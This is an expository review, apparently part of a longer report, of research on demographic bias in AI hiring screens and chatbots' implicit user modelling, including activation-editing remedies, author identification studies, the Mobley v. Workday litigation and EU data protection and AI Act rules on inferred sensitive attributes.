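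Suppose *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3 along it, so *b* = 2. An activation of (1, 3) lies at 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The edit subtracts (3 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.4, 2.2), which lies at 2. It moves every other activation to 2 as well, whatever the applicant's name. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and for every piece of the text.

The linear erasure methods for text in an earlier section are similar to this one, but they usually edit a single representation rather than every layer of a working language model. Setting the position along *u* to zero would be simpler, but Karvonen and Marks found that this could leave Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value that the model normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

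The edit is not guaranteed to erase race and gender from the model. Because step 2 rescales the difference between the groups, their averages can still differ in directions other than *u*, and a linear probe might detect that difference. The edit was meant to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, even if the model still encodes them.

The table shows the results with Meta's details, again averaged over the four instructions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, serves here as a measure of general ability.

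| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 points |

The edit also reduced racial gaps in a selective hiring test for General Motors, from between 2.5 and 5.7 points to 0.6 or less. Karvonen and Marks say the remaining gaps are typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. That is true of the averages, but gaps under individual instructions still reached up to 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender.

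These experiments give unusually direct evidence that the models use the encoded attribute, because changing it changed their decisions. The results are also more encouraging than those of most attempts to remove attributes from X-ray models. The directions came from artificial texts but also worked on real CVs and on college names.

Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Since this is well above either group's earlier rate, the edit must have changed something besides the influence of race. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit's effect on other decisions deserves more attention than they give it. An employer would need to check whether the model still chose suitable people.

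This method also requires access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could edit the four open-weight models but not Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o, which they reached through online services. The companies that run those models could make such edits, but their customers can change only the prompt and the application.

### Later tests and contrary results

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) traced how the direction of bias changed over time by testing 14 models from 2023 to 2026 on pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the models answered yes or no without written reasoning.

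The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. An earlier field experiment with large US employers had found a similar 1.6-point gap in favour of White applicants. The newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap in the other direction, favouring Black applicants by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

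Gao and colleagues suggest that companies first overcorrected when they trained models to behave well and have since improved that training. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, and they include only one model from before the reversal.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used 210 CVs for 14 jobs and varied names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian castes. Four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, showed little or no bias. However, the order in which two CVs appeared, though irrelevant, affected which one a model chose. The models' stated reasons also often did not match their decisions.

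These results show that a large gap is not inevitable, but an employer can't assume that a model with a small gap in one test will have a small gap in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by only 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' test and by 0.5 in Karvonen and Marks's simple test. When Karvonen and Marks included details about Meta, the gap was 8.4 points. Gao and colleagues gave the models each company's name, but no description of its culture.

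In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies that an employer could use without access to a model's internals. They gave five models 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format, with male or female first names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and the difference was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. One remedy, telling the models to ignore gender, made no meaningful difference overall.

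Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but the design almost guaranteed this, because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name. Real CVs also contain colleges, languages and hobbies, which had considerable influence in the other experiments. Anonymising the CVs led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of them.

The studies give no basis for assuming that language models favour or penalise the same group everywhere. Much of the evidence from US-style applications suggests that the models favour women and Black applicants, while the Singapore study found an advantage for Chinese and Caucasian men. An employer therefore needs to test the model and prompt it intends to use on the kind of CV it will screen, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

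### What courts have decided about Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action that job applicants filed in 2023, is the largest legal test of automated screening in the United States. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiffs allege that its AI tools discriminated against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, but no court has found that the tools did so.

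So far, the rulings have decided which claims may go ahead. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for a group claim on age, so that other applicants could be notified and join. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to later changes to the lawsuit. She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

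In one surviving claim, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. The experiments with colleges and hobbies show why that assurance alone can't rule out discrimination, though they are not evidence about Workday's own software.

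On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. It also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings and stresses that they contain arguments, not findings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the people in the age group. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over contain no ages. Meta faced a similar difficulty with race.

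Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a rejection alone is poor evidence that the AI caused it. But the comparison does not show whether older applicants did worse than similarly qualified younger ones at the 112 employers, which a test for age discrimination would need to establish.

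Finally, Workday argues that it made none of the disputed decisions, because recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. How much the software affects those choices depends partly on how closely people follow its advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people followed a biased AI's hiring recommendations up to 90% of the time. The experiment does not establish whether recruiters who use Workday's tools do the same. The judge is due to hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

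## Chatbots that infer who is asking

The wording and topic of a user's messages can suggest who the user is, even though a chatbot has no application to read as a hiring model does. The phrase "no cap" suggests a teenager, and a mention of Kwanzaa suggests a Black American. Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. A writer's age, sex and background affect which words come next, so training rewards a model for picking up on them.

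A chatbot can form an internal estimate of its user's attributes, which researchers call a *user model*. If the estimate changes the chatbot's answers, they call the effect *implicit personalisation*, because the user never stated those attributes.

### A dashboard for the internal estimate

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. They found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat invent 13,900. Each imaginary user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. The probes worked as follows:

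1. Add the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a conversation, as if the chatbot had begun to write it.
2. Record the model's representation of the last piece of text at each layer.
3. Train a linear probe for each group, such as one that separates adolescents from everyone else. Use 80% of the conversations for training and the rest for testing.

To change the estimate, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. The weights of a linear probe form a direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers pushes the estimate towards a group. For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question with opposite settings,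 then had GPT-4 match the answers to the settings, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

| Attribute | Best probe accuracy on test conversations | Answers matched to the right setting |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

The last column is evidence that the chatbot uses what it infers about the user, and some of the changes affected the content of its answers as well as the style. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

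Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the four estimates beside the chat and let users change them. They tried it with 19 people, who asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right more often, about 86% of the time, because all 19 participants had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

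Eight participants were surprised that the estimates existed or were so accurate. Five found them uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half noticed biased answers when they changed the settings. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three found the chatbot's answers more detailed when they set gender to male. Still, participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7.

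### Stereotypes as evidence

A language model asked to write a chat with a male user will probably fill it with stereotypically male topics, so the probes trained on these invented conversations may have learned to detect stereotypes. To separate stereotypes from stated attributes, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes only on introductions in which users either stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. They then applied the probes to template-based conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

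Stereotyped topics alone shifted the estimate. After six rounds of topics associated with Asian people, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stating an attribute reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When users gave their gender and then discussed topics stereotypical of another, the probes showed Llama assigning the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

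Users could not easily discover these inferences by asking. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of replies to direct questions such as "What is my race?" But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

When a user had stated an attribute, Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the model's estimate by pushing its activations towards that attribute. They could not make the models neutral when the user had stated nothing, and pushing towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions.

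### Dialect prejudice

Spelling and grammar can affect a model's judgement of a person even when the topic doesn't change. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this on models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up", and translated them into Standardized American English, as in "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt about its writer and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Tests with unpaired tweets in the two dialects gave broadly similar results.

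The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials with a tweet as the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard dialect. When asked to sentence murderers to life or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the African American English users and 22.8% of the standard dialect users. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures are a useful measure of prejudice rather than a forecast of verdicts. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

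The same models were much more positive when asked openly about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human ratings of its answers. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the words that the models openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the words they associated with the dialect barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result fits Hofmann and colleagues' explanation that developers know about open racism and train against it, while the data for this training contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects.

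Those models are old now, but the problem persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten models still associated African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative housing-related adjectives than they did standard English with the same meaning. Training may add to the bias as well as fail to remove it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, which score answers during training, tended to prefer standard English to African American English.

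### Advice that follows a real conversation

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations from the PRISM dataset, which contains 8,011 chats between people and language models, along with the people's self-reported age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. The researchers added a user question to the end of each chat and gave the result to Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The correct answers should not depend on who was asking, and a doctor had checked this for the medical questions.

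Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same stated qualifications, and Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. For the same symptoms, both were more likely to advise users from most non-White groups to see a doctor, and less likely to advise older users to do so. Their answers to factual questions were more liberal for women and Hispanic users, and more conservative for older and Black users.

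Kearney and colleagues describe the models as "extremely sensitive" to signs of identity. In some domains, the answers to more than half of the questions showed statistically significant differences between Black and White users, or between women and men. But with thousands of conversations, even tiny differences become statistically significant. The largest salary gap was just over $400. In the other domains, the scales on the charts for gender and ethnicity reach about 0.1 in log-odds, and a shift of that size would change a 50% chance of a "yes" by 2.5 percentage points.

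*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of this test with three other models and a second set of conversations. It also found many significant but small differences. Recommended salaries for the two most distinct groups differed by $342 on average and by at most $883. In the other domains, the two most distinct groups received different answers to at most about two of 50 questions. Individual conversations changed the recommended salary far more, by up to $20,000.

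Most of that variation depended on the topic of the earlier conversation. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. In the PRISM conversations, Gemma's recommendations to two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,677 on average if they belonged to the same group, and by $1,681 if they did not. For two users who had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,483 and $1,508, respectively.

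The topic of a conversation can still act as a proxy for a user's demographics. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps to explain why these models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Kearney and colleagues found lower recommended salaries for older users, so the direction may depend on the model. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical analysis, the influence of demographic attributes fell by only about 15%. Topic explains much of the difference in advice between conversations, but a good part of the small gaps between groups remains unexplained.

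The models may not need to recognise a group to treat it differently. In the same 2026 study, Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, tried to infer each PRISM user's attributes from one conversation. It was right about gender 58.6% of the time, against 49.8% for always choosing the most common answer. For ethnicity, it was right 68.4% of the time, below the 73.2% for always choosing the most common answer. Kimi K2.6 ran without extended reasoning, so these scores may underestimate its ability.

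The choice of cue also affects what a study finds. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit descriptions, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes real conversations as the most realistic of these cues, which is a reason to give the small effects more weight than the large ones from artificial chats.

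Tests limited to one conversation may understate the effect in products that remember their users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT-4o statements on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination that fitted either Republican or Democratic voters. They stored these in the product's memory or custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Words such as "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers for the Republican persona, and words such as "democracy" and "global" appeared more often in answers for the Democratic one. The study is small and mostly qualitative, but it illustrates how a model's estimate of a user can persist after the conversation that created it.

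### Guesses without any evidence

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to infer the user's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. The questions gave no clue about the person asking, so the right response was to decline.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named an attribute for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that the person asking was male, White, urban, well educated and well off. For the cruise question, one model guessed that the person was a woman, on the assumption that women plan trips more carefully.

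The prompt asked for a guess, so the audit does not show how often models guess in ordinary use. A model that answers "White" every time has also inferred nothing about the individual. That default can still do harm if it shapes the answer, because everyone outside the majority then gets advice meant for someone else. Panda and colleagues report that inferred attributes can influence later answers, and that telling models to abstain greatly reduces guessing.

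### Tracing the signal inside five models

These behavioural studies do not show what happens inside the model between the cue and the answer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) examined this in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 50 conversations for the study in matched versions. One version contained a cue in each of the user's five turns, such as a food or a cultural reference, and the other had neutral details in the same places. The cues covered three racial groups, two genders and four age groups, but never named them. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

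The researchers measured how much the recommendations changed by comparing the meaning of the films' plot summaries and, separately, by counting how many of the five films GPT-4o classified as stereotypically associated with the group. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues for White users did not change any model's recommendations.

The internal signal is the size of the difference between the activations for the two versions:

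signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

Here, A is the vector of activations at the end of the film request, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers averaged the signal over the layers that mattered most. They found these layers by swapping activations between the two versions and checking how much the output changed.

For cues about Black users, conversations with a stronger signal also had larger changes in recommendations, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the model and measure. For cues about children, the correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. The highest of the 80 correlations was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. Many of the others were close to zero, especially for adults and adolescents, where the recommendations often changed little.

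Such a correlation does not prove that the models represented a user's race or age. The signal measures any difference between the two versions, and a conversation about Kwanzaa differs from a neutral one in topic as well as in what it implies about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of what it implies.

They also combined cues for two attributes, such as race and gender, in one conversation. The resulting difference inside the model was roughly a weighted sum of the differences each cue produced alone. The recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes.

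### Removing one attribute at a time

To test for cause, Yan and colleagues averaged the internal differences for one attribute to get a direction *v* of length 1, then edited the activations *h* of three models as they wrote their recommendations:

*h*′ = *h* − α (*v*·*h*) *v*

With α = 1, this edit deletes the part of the activations that lies along *v*. The most striking results come from α = 5, which reverses that part and makes it four times as large. For example, an activation at 2 along *v* moves to 2 − 5 × 2 = −8.

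At that strength, the edit changed Qwen3-8B's recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. The edit lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.8 points. Karvonen and Marks had likewise found that editing activations worked in hiring where anti-bias instructions did not, but they derived their edit directions from explicit statements of race and gender.

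These ratios come from comparing plot summaries, which also picks up changes unrelated to stereotypes. Counting stereotyped films is a stricter test. Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target attribute, and the count for the target fell significantly in seven. The other attribute's count stayed the same in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral with cues for race and gender, where removing gender reduced gender-typed films by 0.85 out of five and left race-typed films almost unchanged. But in Qwen3-8B, race-typed and age-typed films both fell, by 0.65 and 0.52 respectively.

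One reason for this may be that each direction is an average, so when Yan and colleagues adjusted it to exclude the part it shared with the other attribute, they removed that part only on average. Suppose that race lies along (1, 0), and that the age cues in two conversations produce differences of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their average, (0, 0.8), has no race component, yet deleting (1, 0) alters the age signal in both conversations. The real differences also varied a great deal. Yan and colleagues could reconstruct a conversation's combined difference fairly well from its own separate cues, but hardly at all from another conversation's.

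Later layers can also mix the attributes again, as the smaller combined effect on recommendations suggests. And removing one direction leaves in place anything the model encodes elsewhere, as the erasure experiments on text showed. The researchers did not check whether a probe could still recover the attribute after the edit.

### Private facts in ordinary text

Even a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers could expose private facts about people, because anyone can paste in another person's writing and ask who wrote it or how old the writer is. The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues. According to *SPARC* (2026), they collected 520 real Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand with eight personal attributes, and found that language models could infer these attributes without having memorised the text. Neplenbroek and colleagues add that the models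 came close to human performance.

By late 2026, models could often name the writer of an anonymous text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify a writer from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%.

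Pseudonyms offered limited protection. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by very active users. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so someone trying to expose a writer would know which answers to trust. A name can lead to many sensitive attributes, even though it isn't one itself, and it can connect an anonymous post about an illness to an employer.

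The danger of being identified is greatest for people who have published a lot. Opus 5.5 identified the author of none of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown. Inferring an attribute such as age or sex does not depend on fame in this way, because the same signs recur across many writers. The attack on a Qwen model's internal state in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, described earlier, worked on authors it had not been trained on, though these authors were invented and a language model had written their comments.

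Such inferences can be wrong, which creates a different risk. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study in which six frontier models misjudged a writer's age. The case was chosen to defy stereotypes, and the models' confidence did not match their accuracy.

The defences that keep a model from identifying a writer are weak. Desai and colleagues report that models rarely refuse to name a writer, that rewriting a text with AI only partly hides who wrote it, and that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

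### When adapting to the user helps

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats inference as both a privacy risk and the basis of useful personalisation. A child who asks for films should get suitable ones, and Yan and colleagues warn that removing the age signal could take away this protection. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same drug need different explanations. In the dashboard study, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses and would have welcomed a stereotypical answer based on his actual gender.

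Whether a chatbot should adapt its answer to an inferred attribute depends largely on whether the attribute affects what the right answer is. A low income is a good reason to mention cheaper flights first, but it has no effect on whether direct flights exist. A beginner may need a simpler explanation than an expert, but both explanations should be accurate. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which models gave fewer factual answers to users whose biographies suggested less education or weaker English. Those users got worse service, even if the wording suited them. Medical advice is a harder case because age changes what some symptoms indicate. Kearney and colleagues deliberately excluded such questions, so their results don't show how much adjustment is appropriate for them.

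How the model got the information also matters. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot should remember what users say about themselves and otherwise stay neutral, even if the conversation fits a stereotype. This standard may be too strict when the user is a child who never gives an age. For most other purposes it has little downside, because a chatbot, unlike an X-ray model, can ask the user. A chatbot that tailored its advice to guesses about gender as accurate as Kimi's would get the gender of about four in ten users wrong.

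Developers could test for unequal treatment by giving a model the same question with different estimates of who is asking, then comparing the facts, options and level of detail in its answers separately. They would need to include users for whom the adjustment would be wrong. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), models given speech chose the answer suited to the speaker's age 61 percentage points more often than models given text with no sign of age when the speaker was a child, but 47 points less often when the speaker was an adult. The speech models probably favoured a chatty style for everyone, which would have looked like good adaptation in a test on children alone.

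Letting users see and correct the estimate would help with errors that no developer anticipated, but it also has drawbacks. One participant in the dashboard study said that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to set their own status to "low". Others feared that the information would be used to target advertisements.

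## Law on inferred sensitive attributes

A chatbot can guess a user's ethnicity from a conversation in which the user stated nothing sensitive. Data protection law covers that guess only if the law protects facts that someone could infer, as well as facts that people have disclosed.

The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership, and data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing includes collecting, storing, analysing and publishing. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent and medical care. Article 9 does not list sex or age, so it does not cover a model that infers only those.

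### A partner's name on a public website

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on inferred attributes in *Case C-184/20* (2022). Lithuanian law required people in public service, including the heads of some publicly funded bodies, to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The director of an environmental organisation that received public money did not file a declaration. The commission found in February 2018 that he had broken the law, and he challenged its decision in a court in Vilnius.

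A declaration had to name the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. Lithuanian law already kept "special personal data" off the website, but a name alone isn't special data. The Vilnius court pointed out that readers could work out someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and asked the CJEU whether publishing such details counted as processing a special category of data.

The CJEU held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation is processing of a special category under Article 9 of the GDPR. It rejected a distinction based on the article's wording, which is that data can "reveal" something indirectly, but "concerning" sexual orientation seems to require a closer link. The GDPR defines data concerning health as data that reveal something about a person's health, so the two words must be close in meaning. A narrow definition would also defeat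 the purpose of Article 9, which is to give extra protection where misuse could seriously harm someone's private life.

### Data that could reveal an attribute nobody wants to know

The Lithuanian commission had no interest in learning anyone's sexual orientation. Many developers are in a similar position, because their models could reveal attributes they never try to extract.

On a broad reading of the judgment, Article 9 applies to any data that can reveal a special category, whatever the organisation does with them. An employer that stores CVs that list Tamil or Malay as a language would be processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and so would a company that stores representations from which a probe can recover race.

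The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) supports this reading. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not explicitly consented to the processing of health data. The customers had entered only their names, delivery addresses and orders. The court held that these were health data even if it was only probable that the medicine was for the customer. It added that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the organisation is trying to obtain it. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the court's Advocate General, who advises it before a ruling, had reached the opposite conclusion.

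The court had taken a similar view of Facebook's data in a 2023 case against Meta. It held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set. The numbers in a representation may encode both disease and race, so they arguably form such a set, though the case was about data from websites and apps.

Supporters of a narrow reading can point out that anyone could draw the inferences in these cases from a partner's name or an order for a medicine, whereas reading race from a representation takes access to the model, a labelled dataset and a trained probe. The GDPR's preamble also states that photographs should not automatically count as special category data, though that passage is about biometric data. And if every remote inference counted, nearly all personal data would be special category data,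 and many ordinary services would need explicit consent.

In July 2026, the CJEU's *Case C-474/24* limited what counts as health data. Austrian authorities published the names of athletes banned for doping, and four athletes argued that this revealed information about their health. The court held that a ban is not, in principle, health data, and that the name of the prohibited substance is generally not health data either. The name may count as health data when combined with other information, for example if an athlete takes a drug for a particular illness without having applied for a medical exemption.

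This ruling gives the narrow reading only limited support. The court asked what a reader could deduce from the published information, regardless of what the authorities meant to reveal. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that nobody uses the attribute. It is better to argue that nobody could realistically infer it, but a successful probe undermines that defence. The ruling also left room for inferences from combined information, and neural networks are good at combining many weak clues.

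None of these judgments concerned a model's internal representations. The court has not said how accurate an inference must be, or whether it counts if only a machine can make it. If the standard is what the best available model can infer, more ordinary data will count as sensitive as models improve. The broad reading could also discourage audits, since a developer who runs a probe for race may create evidence that Article 9 applies.

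### The argument over declared purposes

Three years before the Lithuanian case, Song and Shmatikov raised a different objection to the GDPR. The regulation requires organisations to tell people the purposes for which they collect data and, where they rely on consent, to get consent for those purposes. Song and Shmatikov argue that nobody can determine everything a trained model has learned, so nobody can disclose it or ask for consent to it. They conclude that learning cannot be a regulated "purpose". Deleting the training data, as described earlier, would not stop someone from converting a gender classifier to recognise race.

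One proposal is that regulators focus on how people apply models. The rules would ensure that applications respect privacy and fairness, while accepting that the models "may still recognize and use sensitive attributes".

The best reply is that the GDPR requires an organisation to state what it will do with personal data, and restricts it from later doing something incompatible. It doesn't require a list of everything a model has learned. A company that converts its gender classifier and runs it on customers' photographs has started a new activity, which needs its own legal justification. On this view, purpose limitation already governs how people apply models, and Song and Shmatikov's proposal describes much of what the law does. *Lindenapotheke* strengthens the reply, because the ban on processing special categories applies whatever purpose the organisation declares.

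The reply works for deliberate extraction, but less well for the bank in the first section, whose model reconstructs ethnicity from the side of town where applicants live. The bank told applicants that it would use their data to assess credit, and it did only that. It would not violate purpose limitation, even though the model's decisions depend on ethnicity. Finding that dependence requires testing the decisions, which is closer to what Song and Shmatikov recommend.

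The proposal to regulate how models are applied also has a gap. If a service sends representations to a server and an attacker copies them, the attacker can infer race even if the service never misuses its model. Rules on applications would therefore have to be combined with rules on what organisations may store and share. The GDPR has such rules, including a duty to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

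### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, depends much more on a system's purpose than Article 9 of the GDPR does. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to deduce or infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data here means data produced by technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some police work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

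Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier would probably be legal under this provision, even though a probe can read race from it, because the provision does not list gender and nobody built the classifier to infer race. If someone replaced its final layers and used it to sort people by race, that use would be banned. The ban therefore covers deliberately extracting race from a model, but not a model that only encodes race or uses it incidentally while performing a different task.

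It also covers only biometric data, so it does not apply to a hiring model that infers ethnicity from the languages and hobbies in a CV, or to a chatbot that infers religion from typed messages. The GDPR and EU discrimination law may still apply to both.

### Permission to test for bias

An employer normally has to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring model treats ethnic groups differently. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of that information. A company can therefore comply with data protection law by not collecting it, but then have no way to tell whether its model discriminates. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines how the original AI Act tried to resolve this conflict between data protection and non-discrimination.

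An audit for discrimination can require sensitive data on thousands of people. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one ethnic group and 50% of another. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real gap of this size), an auditor needs about 385 people from each group. If the smaller group makes up only 5% of applicants and nobody knows who belongs to it, the auditor has to record the ethnicity of about 4,100 randomly chosen applicants.

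The original AI Act let providers of *high-risk* systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. High-risk is a legal class that includes many systems for hiring, education and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a wider one, Article 4a. The new article extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools whose biases could keep some groups from getting public permits and licences.

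The permission has strict conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient.
- The company must limit reuse of the data, secure them with methods such as pseudonymisation, and control and document who has access.
- Other parties may not receive or access the data.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
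- Its records must explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

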